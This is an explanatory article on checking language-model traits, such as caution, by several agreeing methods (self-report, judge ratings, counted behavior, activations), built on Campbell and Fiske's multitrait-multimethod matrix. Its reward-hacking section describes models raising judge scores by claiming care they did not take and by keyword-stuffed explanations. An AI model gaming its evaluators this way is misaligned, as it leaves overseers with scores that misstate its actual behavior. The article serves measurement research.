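# Checking a language model's traits by several methods when the model is trained on the measurements

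## Four ways to measure a model's traits, and what training does to a measurement

A language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Models differ in how they behave. For example, some refuse borderline requests that others accept, and some prefer a risky bet to a certain payoff. Researchers describe such differences as traits, which are lasting tendencies, such as caution or warmth, that an observer infers from many observations and never sees directly. The observer sees a score, which depends partly on the trait and partly on the method, the procedure that produced the score.

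In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a trait measure deserves trust only when independent methods agree about the trait and distinguish it from other traits. Psychologists don't alter people to improve their questionnaire scores, but developers regularly retrain models, often guided by the measurements. Agreement between methods may not mean the same thing after that training.

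The word "trait" is useful only if a model behaves somewhat consistently across tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three tasks: flying a drone in uncertain wind, assigning urgency levels to patients, and allocating investments. In each task the model first stated how risky the situation looked and then chose an action, so the researchers could compare how boldly the models acted at the same level of perceived risk. Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with the patients and the money. Five models is a small sample, but the result makes it reasonable to treat caution as a trait that a model can have.

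### Four scores for caution

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to be risk-averse about money and other resources, on the theory that a risk-averse AI with bad aims would sooner accept modest pay for cooperating than gamble on rebellion. They wanted a particular degree of caution. Their ideal agent values x dollars at −e^(−0.01x), a curve that flattens quickly, so a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth about $38 to it, and it would take a sure $40 instead. But it would also take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5, so a model that refuses that bet is more cautious than they intended.

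The easiest way to find out how cautious a model is would be to ask it. A self-report is a score computed from what the model says about itself, usually on a questionnaire. DOSPERT, a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people, lists 30 risky activities in areas such as gambling, health and recreation, and asks how likely the respondent would be to engage in each, from 1 to 7. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, gave it to four models one item at a time. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each rating, scored the item by how far the ratings 5 to 7 outweighed the ratings 1 to 3, and averaged the item scores. A low average means the model describes itself as cautious. But the answer can depend on how the question is asked. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument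 Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to measure the same tendencies with two kinds of items: statements to rate and short scenarios with four options. The two formats produced unrelated rankings of the 25 models.

For a judge rating, the developer gives a batch of the model's answers to ordinary requests to a second language model, the judge, along with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. For caution, one criterion might be that the model warns the user before an irreversible step. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Judges can give credit for the mere claim of having done well. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that when answers flagged by keyword matching for claims that they were correct or met the rubric were graded a second time, their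 mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The second grader had to quote supporting text, which is a stricter standard, so undeserved credit for such claims may not explain the whole drop.

Counted behavior is a score that a fixed rule computes from what the model does, without a rater. In the Columbia Card Task, which Kocielnik and colleagues also used, the player faces 32 face-down cards, knows how many of them are loss cards, and says how many to turn over. Each gain card adds points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round, so turning over more cards means taking more risk. Dhoot and colleagues instead counted the share of choices between gambles in which the model picked the option that their ideal agent would pick. Such a rule is exact, but it may count the wrong thing. Contreras tried counting refusal phrases as a sign of guardedness, the trait in that study closest to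 caution, but discarded the count after finding that people tended to rate models with more of these phrases as *less* guarded.

The last method looks inside. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, and an activation reading is a score computed from those numbers. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, set out a recipe for personality traits that carries over to caution:

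1. Run the model on the same questions under an instruction to show the trait, an instruction to avoid it, and a neutral instruction. Average the activations for each condition.
2. Subtract the "avoid" average from the "show" average. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
3. Project the neutral average onto the line between the other two. This gives a number from 0 (at the "avoid" end) to 1 (at the "show" end).
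4. Convert that number into a trait score. A judge has rated the "show" and "avoid" answers from 0 to 100, and the neutral score falls proportionally between the two ratings. If they are 80 and 20 and the neutral average lies 0.4 of the way along, the score is 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44.

A direction built from contrasting instructions also picks up whatever else differs between them. Kocielnik and colleagues built one from prompts such as "Flip as many cards as possible" and their cautious opposites. When they added the direction to a model's activations, the model took more risk in the task. They then removed components tied to surface features, such as talk of large quantities, and only 32% of the effect on behavior remained. A reading along the original direction could therefore reflect a preference for large numbers rather than for risk.

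These four methods partly overlap. A judge scores samples of behavior, which can be the same samples used for counted behavior. If the judge reads the transcripts of the card game, for example, the two methods differ only in the scorer. The choice of scorer still matters. When Contreras had human raters and judges score the same models for verbosity, the judges' ratings had a correlation of .87 with the number of words, compared with .44 for the human ratings. A mistaken judge can also distort the activation score, because the recipe of Ma and colleagues uses a judge to set both ends of its scale. When two methods err in the same cases, they have a shared blind spot, and comparing them does not reveal the error.

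### Correlation, reliability and validity

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. For example, 25 models might each get a questionnaire score and a judge rating. If the ratings rise in exact proportion as the questionnaire scores rise, the correlation is 1. If one score doesn't help predict the other, the correlation is near 0, and if high scores on one go with low scores on the other, it is negative.

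Reliability is a measure's agreement with itself. Researchers can check it by giving a questionnaire twice, or by comparing some of its items with the rest, to see whether the same models score high. Validity is whether the score reflects the trait it is supposed to reflect. One kind of evidence for validity is convergent validity, the agreement between different methods that measure the same trait. The 2025 article *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives the usual rules of thumb, a correlation of about .8 between two sittings of one test and at least .5 between two measures of one trait.

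A measure can pass the first check and fail the second. The items for each trait on Contreras's questionnaire were highly consistent with one another, with reliabilities of .93 or more. Yet the models' self-reported guardedness correlated −.14 with ratings by people who had read the models' answers. The raters are probably not to blame, because their guardedness ratings correlated .63 with those of the judges, which indicates that readers could detect something in the answers.

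The same difficulty occurs in people. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of risk-taking from more than half a million respondents. Questions about willingness to take risks had an average reliability of .61, compared with .25 for behavioral tasks. The average correlation between any two measures was .17, and between measures of different kinds it was around .1 or lower.

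Noise explains some of this, but probably not most of it. Random error limits the correlation between two measures to the square root of the product of their reliabilities, here √(.61 × .25), or about .39. The observed correlation is far lower. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. They suggest, among other explanations, that the tasks partly measure skill with numbers. This is a problem for the developer, since two methods may give different results for a model's caution either because one of them is bad or because "caution" covers more than one thing.

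### When the score becomes the goal

After measuring the model, the developer can change it. A common way is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model writes an answer to a prompt, usually several. The judge scores each one against the rubric, and the score serves as the reward. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The process repeats with new prompts for hundreds of rounds or more. Developers use judges for open-ended work, where no simple check exists, because nobody has to supply a correct answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the approach to Constitutional AI, a method that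 guides training with a fixed list of written principles.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise tends to average out over many answers, but bias does not. If the judge favors long answers, or answers that claim to be careful, then claiming more care earns reward just as taking more care does, and training reinforces both in the same way. Writing "I have weighed the risks" is also much easier than weighing them. When training raises the score through the bias, researchers call it reward hacking.

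This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Soviet planners got large nails when they judged factories by the weight of their output and small nails when they judged them by the number produced. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this typically happens in language models. As training pushes harder on a learned reward, the reward can keep rising while people's preference for the model's outputs levels off and then declines. Training on an imperfect score can therefore bring real improvement at first, but the score alone does not show when the improvement has stopped.

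Optimization pressure is any process that favors models with higher scores on a measure. Training is the most direct form, because the score, or material made to fit the test, shapes the model itself. Dhoot and colleagues compared their own method, which worked from a written description of a cautious character, with three that trained on the test's own format, a menu of gambles with stated odds. When they replaced the menu with a request to divide a budget freely, models trained on menus often followed their training template and staked everything on the gamble. Across several changes of format, though, training on menus did much worse than the character description on only two models, and as well or better on the other two.

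Choosing among versions of a model by score does not change the versions themselves. A developer might train twenty and keep the one with the highest caution score. That version is probably more cautious than average, but measurement error probably raised its score too. If caution and error both follow bell curves of equal spread, half of the winner's expected lead over the average score is error, so selection still helps, but less than the scores indicate. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews other distributions. Selection stays useful when extreme values of the real goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common, picking the top scorers stops helping and eventually makes results on the real goal worse, because the highest scores then come mostly from extreme errors.

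A developer's repeated adjustment is the easiest pressure to overlook, because no single step looks like training on the test. Someone rewords a prompt, changes the training data or tweaks the rubric, then runs the measurement again and keeps whatever helped. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which the judge's own prompt was adjusted. After tuning on 15 code directories, the prompt matched human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 repositories it matched only 51.9%. In an automated version of the process, a program kept rewriting another model's prompt. By the end, every explanation was wrapped in stock phrases full of keywords the judge favored, which raised the score without improving the explanations.

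Requiring all four methods to agree might make it harder to raise a model's score without changing the trait. A model that says it is careful may persuade a judge, but saying so should not change how many cards it turns, and a habit of turning few cards should not change its answers about gambling or health. Making the model cautious may be the easiest way to move all four scores together. Campbell, who wrote about the corruption of social statistics in the 1970s, assumed that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, though he knew of an earlier writer who doubted it. The developer can also train the model on all four scores, and some of them may be wrong in the same way.

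## Campbell and Fiske's matrix and its tests

Two scores for caution can agree without either measuring caution. If a questionnaire and a judge both give more capable models higher scores, the two sets of scores will correlate whether or not capable models are cautious. A developer who measures only caution won't notice this, but one who also measures warmth and honesty may see all the scores rise and fall together. This is why Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked researchers to measure several traits, each by several methods, and to examine all the correlations together.

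Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Differences in scores that come from the method are called method variance. For example, some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which raises their scores on several traits together. A researcher with only one method can't separate method variance from differences in the trait.

### Building the matrix

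In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a guide for students, Trochim illustrates the made-up numbers in the 1959 paper with named traits and methods. Suppose a researcher wants to measure three traits in sixth-graders: self-esteem (A); self-disclosure (B), or how readily they tell others about themselves; and locus of control (C), or how far they think their own actions determine what happens to them. Each child fills in a questionnaire (method 1), and a teacher (method 2) and a parent (method 3) rate the child. Each child then has nine scores, and correlating every pair of scores across the children gives 36 correlations.

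| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (.89) | | | | | | | | |
| B1 | .51 | (.89) | | | | | | | |
| C1 | .38 | .37 | (.76) | | | | | | |
| A2 | **.57** | .22 | .09 | (.93) | | | | | |
| B2 | .22 | **.57** | .10 | .68 | (.94) | | | | |
| C2 | .11 | .11 | **.46** | .59 | .58 | (.84) | | | |
| A3 | **.56** | .22 | .11 | **.67** | .42 | .33 | (.94) | | |
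| B3 | .23 | **.58** | .12 | .43 | **.66** | .34 | .67 | (.92) | |
| C3 | .11 | .11 | **.45** | .34 | .32 | **.58** | .58 | .60 | (.85) |

The numbers in parentheses are the reliabilities of the nine measures and form the reliability diagonal. The bold numbers form the validity diagonals, one for each pair of methods. Each bold number is the correlation between two methods' measures of the same trait, which Campbell and Fiske call a validity. The other numbers fall into two kinds of triangle. A heterotrait-monomethod triangle holds correlations between different traits measured by the same method, such as the .51 between self-esteem and self-disclosure on the questionnaire. A heterotrait-heteromethod triangle holds correlations between different traits measured by different methods, such as the .22 between self-esteem on the questionnaire and the teacher's rating of self-disclosure.

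Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. The validities should be clearly different from zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each validity should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method.
3. A measure should correlate more strongly with another method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measures of other traits.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another in every triangle.

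Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity.

The validity for self-esteem between the questionnaire and the teacher's ratings is .57, well above zero. It is higher than the correlations in its row and column between measures that share neither trait nor method (.22, .09, .22 and .11), so it passes the second criterion. It is also higher than the .51 correlation between self-esteem and self-disclosure on the questionnaire, so the questionnaire measure of self-esteem passes the third. But the teacher's ratings of self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate .68, which is higher than .57, so the teacher's measure of self-esteem fails the third criterion.

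All three questionnaire measures pass the third criterion, but all six ratings by teachers and parents fail it, because each correlates more strongly with some other trait rated by the same adult than with the questionnaire's measure of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was typical of research on individual differences. The made-up data do meet the fourth criterion, since self-esteem and self-disclosure are the most closely related pair in every triangle.

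A developer who measured caution, warmth and honesty by all four of the methods for language models would have twelve scores and 66 correlations. Only 18 of these would be validities. The other 48 would show how much correlation to expect when two measures share only a method, or neither a trait nor a method.

### Peer ratings, rats and psychology students

Published data looked worse than the made-up example. In 1934 Truman Kelley and A. C. Krey had measured eight traits in schoolchildren by ratings from other students and by a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske used the four traits with the highest validities. Peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, nearly as high as the ratings' own reliabilities of .82 and .80. The validities, which are the correlations between the two methods' measures of the same trait, were .13 for courtesy, .12 for honesty, .10 for poise and .16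 for school drive. Only the validity for school drive was higher than all the correlations in its row and column that shared neither trait nor method.

The peer ratings probably show the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences the ratings of particular qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding a correlation of .63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. Thorndike could only argue that this was implausibly high, whereas a matrix lets researchers compare such a correlation with the one another method gives for the same traits. In a 1956 study by G. D. Mayo, peer ratings of intelligence and effort correlated .66, while objective measures of the same two traits correlated .10. The peer rating of intelligence correlated .46 with the objective measure of intelligence and also .46 with the objective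 measure of effort.

Language models that act as judges show halo too, though perhaps less than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined twelve judges that scored essays on several qualities, using a statistic meant to exclude correlation that arises because good writers tend to be good at several things. On one set of essays the judges had a median halo of .19, compared with .36 and .47 for two human raters. On another the median was .37, compared with .53 and .59. No judge exceeded the higher human figure on either set. A common precaution is to have the judge assess one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did in its main runs. This keeps the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the same answer each time, so a good general impression could raise every verdict.

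Replacing raters with counts does not remove method variance. Campbell and Fiske included a 1937 study of rats in which measures of hunger and thirst taken in an activity wheel correlated .87, about as high as their reliabilities of .83 and .92. Hunger measured in the wheel correlated only .48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. Perhaps some rats ran more than others whether they were hungry or thirsty. A language model could likewise look consistent because it tends to pick the first option on a menu, and a fixed scoring rule would count those choices like any others.

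The best data that Campbell and Fiske found came from an assessment of 124 first-year students of clinical psychology. The students rated themselves on 22 traits and were rated on the same traits by a staff panel and by three teammates who had lived with them for six days. Teammates and staff agreed best, with a correlation of .71 for assertiveness. But the staff had seen the other ratings before making their own, so Campbell and Fiske put more weight on the correlations between teammates' ratings and self-ratings, which were .46 for assertiveness and .14 for "unshakable poise". For 13 of the 22 traits, the correlations between different raters' scores for the same trait were reliably higher, in all three pairings of raters, than the correlations that shared neither trait nor method. Even for assertiveness, one of the better traits, students' self-ratings correlated slightly more with their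 teammates' ratings of how talkative they were (.48) than with their teammates' ratings of how assertive they were (.46).

When two methods disagree, one of them may be bad or the trait may not be a single thing. Campbell and Fiske add the possibility that neither method measures the trait. A developer's next step depends on which explanation is right. If a model is cautious with money but not with files, improving the tests won't make them agree, and the developer needs to split "caution" into two traits.

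### Independence comes in degrees

Campbell and Fiske wanted methods that share no source of error, but they knew researchers would rarely have them. They described independence as a matter of degree, which puts reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is the agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Giving the same questionnaire twice lies at the reliability end. Comparing two halves of it is slightly closer to validity, because the items differ. For a language model, running the same judge twice on the same answers tests reliability. Comparing two judges from one developer is probably still closer to reliability than to validity. Comparing a judge's scores with the number of cards the model turns over is much closer to validity.

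Because the methods are not fully independent, a validity means little until someone compares it with the correlations around it. In the made-up table, the validities average .64 for teacher and parent and .53 for teacher and questionnaire. But the correlations that share neither trait nor method are also higher for teacher and parent, averaging .36 compared with .14. The teacher and the parent appear to share some method variance, which raises every correlation between them. On average, the validities exceed these other correlations by .27 for teacher and parent and by .39 for teacher and questionnaire, so the pair that agrees better has the smaller margin.

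Campbell and Fiske call this margin relative validity. It is evidence that two measures share something specific to the trait, beyond what their methods share. They thought it was perhaps all that researchers could hope for in practice. A validity correlation could be interpreted on its own only if the traits were unrelated and the methods independent. Correlations of zero in the surrounding triangles would not prove that these conditions hold, since a negative correlation between traits can cancel a positive one between methods.

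Two clearly different methods are enough to show some convergence, but discrimination can never be fully established, because a researcher can only show that a measure differs from measures of the other traits in the matrix. A caution score that is distinct from warmth and honesty scores might still measure verbosity.

### From inspection to factor models

Researchers soon found fault with the statistics, and in 1986 Schmitt and Stults described three main criticisms in *Methodology Review*. First, Campbell and Fiske gave no way to measure how far a matrix meets their criteria, so two people could look at the same table and disagree. Second, they used raw correlations, which mix method variance with random error. Third, their comparisons assumed, without saying so, that traits and methods are uncorrelated, that methods are uncorrelated with each other, and that a method affects all traits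 equally. A judge that dislikes blunt answers would violate the last assumption, since bluntness probably affects its ratings of warmth more than its ratings of caution.

Kelley and Krey's word-association test for courtesy had a reliability of only .28, so random error matters in their data. Dividing each correlation by the highest value that the reliabilities allow gives a rough correction. The validity, which is the correlation between the two measures of courtesy, rises from .13 to about .27. That is still far below the correlation between peer ratings of courtesy and honesty, which rises from .74 to about .91.

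An early answer to the demand for numbers was to average each kind of correlation and subtract. Schmitt and Stults show this with a 1980 study by King, Hunter and Schmidt, in which five raters scored people on four aspects of job performance. Correlations that shared neither the aspect nor the rater averaged .29, those that shared only the rater averaged .52, and those that shared only the aspect averaged .42. This gives four shares of the variance:

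- general differences between people: .29
- halo: .52 − .29 = .23
- the particular aspects of performance: .42 − .29 = .13
- everything else, including random error: 1 − .29 − .23 − .13 = .35

Halo therefore accounted for more of the variance than the distinctions the raters were supposedly making. But this method describes the matrix as a whole and can't show which measure is at fault. It also can't show whether the .29 is another bias that the raters share or is real, since people who do one part of a job well may do the rest well.

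Factor models can assess each measure separately. A factor is an unobserved variable that a statistical program infers from a pattern of correlations. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* sets out the best-known version, the correlated-trait correlated-method model. For a single score it amounts to this:

score = constant + (trait loading × trait) + (method loading × method) + error

Each loading measures how strongly the score depends on that factor. The model assumes that traits, methods and errors are uncorrelated with one another, but traits can correlate with other traits, and methods with other methods. If all the variables are standardized, the squared loadings are shares of the score's variance. For example, if a judge's rating of caution has a trait loading of .6 and a method loading of .7, its variance is 36% trait, 49% method and 15% error.

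Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the program fitting this model often fails to settle on an answer or returns impossible ones, such as negative variances, even on data simulated to fit the model. Simpler versions fail less often because they assume more. One treats the methods as uncorrelated and another drops one of the method factors, but specialists disagree about which to use. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* adds that researchers often pick a model without considering whether their methods are interchangeable, like several raters of the same kind, or different in structure, like a self-rating and a rating by someone else. A questionnaire and an activation reading clearly aren't interchangeable, though three similar judges come closer.

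Marsh and colleagues propose keeping the 1959 criteria but improving the statistics used to apply them. They measure each combination of trait and method with several items where possible, so that a factor model can estimate the correlations with random error removed. They then express each criterion as a difference between averages, with a standard error, so that a researcher can test whether the validities exceed the comparison values. They also treat traits and methods symmetrically, because either may be a nuisance in one study and the subject of another.

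Their example uses 18,047 eighth-graders from four countries and measures five traits (such as self-concept, intrinsic motivation and achievement) in five school subjects, which take the place of methods. Correlations for the same trait across subjects averaged .43. This was .28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only .04 higher than the average for different traits in the *same* subject. With so many students, the .04 difference is statistically clear, though too small to matter much. Its sign also reverses if the researcher wants to know whether measures of the same subject, rather than the same trait, correlate more strongly, because the same two averages are then subtracted in the opposite order.

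The example shows how to run the tests, but it is weak evidence about agreement between independent procedures. Four of the five traits came from the students' own answers to rating items, and achievement and aspirations had only one indicator per subject, which limits the correction for error. The most useful finding for other matrices may be that about a third of the variance belonged to particular combinations of trait and subject. Standard factor models assume that trait and method effects add up, so they cannot represent a method that distorts one trait but not another.

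### What takes the place of the students

A correlation requires many cases that differ from one another. Campbell and Fiske had data on schoolchildren, rats and psychology students. A single language model has only one caution score per method, and correlating the methods across repeated runs would not show how caution varies. The developer therefore has to choose a population of cases, and the correlations will depend on that choice.

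The obvious population is a set of different models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used 53 models from 31 families to adapt the matrix to standard tests of capability and safety. Models in the same family tend to score alike, so they resampled whole families when they estimated the uncertainty. Contreras had each of 25 models answer every questionnaire item 30 times, but weighted the answers so that each model counted once, because asking the same model again does not add another case. With so few cases, the estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for one correlation of .40 ran from −.18 to .70. Samples this small cannot detect margins like the .04 in the school data, which covered 18,047 students.

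Models also differ in many ways at once, and Desai and colleagues caution that general ability may drive scores on many of their tests, whatever each is supposed to measure. Answering style can also drive scores on questionnaires. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes most of the difference between models on a standard personality inventory to response bias rather than traits.

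A developer could instead use checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved during training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, across 85 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Scores from two wordings in which the user stated an opposing opinion correlated .97 across the checkpoints. This correlation is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether two measures move together as one model changes. But two measures that both drift upward during training will correlate even if they have nothing else in common, just as children's height and vocabulary do. Correlating the *changes* from one checkpoint to the next would be a stricter test. Also, because the two wordings are very similar methods, the .97 is closer to a reliability than to a validity.

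The easiest population to create is a set of personas. The researcher tells one model to answer in different roles, such as a retired nurse or a young stockbroker, and treats each persona as a case. But how much the personas differ depends on the model. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models answered survey questions in the roles of 30 real people. On one item, the personas varied less than the people did for 29 of the 31 models. One of these models gave the answer 2 in 552 of 560 draws. Campbell and Fiske warned about this problem, which statisticians call restriction of range. If the cases hardly differ on a trait, correlations involving that trait shrink. They considered it worse when the range is narrow for only some traits, because the matrix then makes some traits look less valid than others for no good reason.

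Personas can also differ too much, or in the wrong way. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas each. In some models, groups of personas scored more than six standard deviations apart on a personality questionnaire, where a gap of two is considered huge among people. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the model with the widest spread on one item based its answers almost entirely on one line of the persona description. Its answers correlated −.94 with that line and only −.10 with the real people's answers. A questionnaire and a judge could agree very well about such personas because both would reflect the same line of the prompt.

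Results from one population need not hold in another. Models with higher self-reported caution might take fewer risks than other models, even if versions of the same model with higher self-reported caution take just as many risks as its other versions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) therefore estimated the link between self-report and behavior separately within and between models. Within each of 11 models, it also compared variation produced by personas with variation produced by a grid of parameter settings. No model with a zero or negative correlation under the grid had a clearly positive one under personas. For a developer about to train one model, checkpoints and alternative versions of that model are probably the most relevant cases, even though they are the least independent.

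### Errors that stay where they are

Using the scores does not increase the errors described in the 1959 paper, such as a rater's halo effect or a rat's liking for the wheel. The nearest thing to an exception is the psychology students' tendency to rate themselves favorably. Campbell and Fiske treated this as a response habit that narrowed the range of the self-ratings and so weakened their agreement with other people's ratings.

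Campbell and Fiske expected researchers to revise their tests in response to the matrix by dropping bad methods, sharpening vague concepts and trying again. The paper does not consider a subject that someone retrains on the tests until its scores improve. A matrix computed before such training shows how often two methods erred together when nothing rewarded those errors. If both methods score a certain kind of answer too highly but models rarely give it, the shared error will hardly affect the correlations. Training on the scores can then make that answer common.

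## Do self-reports, ratings and counted behavior agree in language models?

Training can only spoil agreement that already exists, so a developer who wants several methods to agree about a model's caution needs to know how well they agree before the model is trained on any of them. Published correlations between methods range from strongly negative to above .9. Much of that spread depends on how different the methods were and on whether researchers compared different models or one model playing different people.

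### Two questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues applied the 1959 matrix to 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) and reported some of the highest figures. They gave each model two questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, that measure the Big Five, the traits personality psychologists use most often: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. To get many cases from each model, they varied the prompt by combining 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with five wordings of the instructions and five of the response scale. This made 1,250 versions of each model.

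In three sizes of the Llama 2 base model, which has only learned to continue text, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of about zero. The average was between .59 and about .8 in the chat versions, which had further training to follow instructions, and .90 in the two best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. The traits were also fairly distinct in Flan-PaLM 540B, where correlations between the questionnaires were .51 higher for the same trait than for different traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average correlation of .84 for the same trait, but this margin was .28, below the .40 that the researchers required.

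By the 1959 standard, a correlation of .90 between two questionnaires is closer to a reliability than to a validity, because in both the same model rates statements about itself on a five-point scale. Statements such as "I am the life of the party" and "I see myself as someone who is talkative" ask nearly the same thing, so a model that overstates its sociability on one questionnaire will probably do so on the other. Each pair of scores also came from the same self-description in the prompt. Low correlations are more informative than high ones here, because a questionnaire that correlates poorly with another questionnaire is unlikely to correlate well with any other measure.

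Serapio-García and colleagues recognized this problem, which psychologists call common method bias, and added a test with a different method. They told four models what personality to show, at nine levels from extremely low to extremely high, and had them write social media posts. A research tool that estimates personality from text then scored the posts. These scores correlated .67 on average with the questionnaire scores, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. The two methods are clearly different, but the prompts for both tasks described the personality in the same plain adjectives. The result therefore shows that a model can follow a description in two formats, but not whether the scores would also correlate if the prompts didn't specify a personality.

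### Twenty-five models as they are

Contreras tested that with 25 models from 17 developers. Questionnaires written for people might fail simply because they ask about the wrong things, so the study used 300 new items about what language models do, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate and 60 were scenarios. A factor analysis of the answers to the statements kept 100 of them and sorted these into five traits:

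- responsiveness: adapting to the user and giving structured, engaged answers
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment
- guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests and being cautious
- boldness: being original, confident and opinionated
- verbosity: adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help

Each model also answered 20 everyday requests five times, which produced 2,500 samples of behavior. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the samples on all five traits, but no judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people also gave 906 ratings to 300 of the samples. The table shows how the scores correlate across the 25 models. The last column gives the correlation between self-report and human ratings, corrected for random error.

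| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judges | Human ratings and judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
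| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

People and judges agree moderately well about how the models behave, with a mean correlation of .51 (95% interval .28 to .66). The models' self-descriptions agree with neither, and their mean correlation with the human ratings is .09 (interval −.07 to .18). For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

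Noisy ratings do not explain the gap. Given the reliabilities, self-report could have correlated with the human ratings at up to .55 to .78, depending on the trait, and four of the five correlations remain small after correcting for unreliability. Noise is an especially poor explanation for guardedness, which had the most reliable human ratings. Verbosity may be a real exception, since its correlation of .40 is 71% of the highest possible value, but the interval for that correlation includes zero. Models that called themselves verbose also did not write noticeably longer answers, as self-reported verbosity correlated at .12 with word count.

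The agreement between people and judges should also count for less, because both rated answers to the same 20 requests on the same five statements. Their methods differ mainly in who does the scoring. If those requests give a misleading picture of a model, they will mislead both people and judges. Their agreement of .51 therefore lies somewhere between a reliability and a validity on Campbell and Fiske's continuum.

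Perhaps 20 everyday requests give a model too few chances to be guarded. On the four requests meant to bring out guardedness, self-report and human ratings correlated .35, compared with −.14 on all 20. But each model had only a handful of ratings on those four requests, and the interval again includes zero. The same restriction changed the correlation for responsiveness to −.42, but the human ratings used had a reliability of about zero. Twenty-five models are also too few to establish whether self-reports and ratings agree on any single trait. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The data rule out moderate agreement on average across traits, but not for guardedness or verbosity.

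Researchers can also use existing records instead of choosing requests. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares self-reports with records of tasks that AI agents had already carried out, and uses only behaviors consistent enough to count as traits.

### Whether one factor can explain the three scores

On responsiveness, the self-reports correlate .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. This is odd because the judges' and human ratings agree with each other (.59). If all three methods measured the same thing, self-reports that correlate with the judges' ratings should also correlate somewhat with the human ratings. Contreras derives the smallest correlation between self-reports and human ratings that this would allow.

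Suppose that a single factor accounts for all the agreement between the three scores, and that their errors are unrelated. Let a, b and c be the loadings of self-report, judges and human ratings on the factor, none of them negative. With standardized scores, the correlation between two methods is the product of their loadings:

- self-report and judges: a × b
- judges and human ratings: b × c
- self-report and human ratings: a × c

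Multiplying the first two correlations gives a × b² × c. A loading cannot exceed 1, so b² cannot either, and therefore:

r(self-report, human) = a × c ≥ a × b² × c = r(self-report, judges) × r(judges, human)

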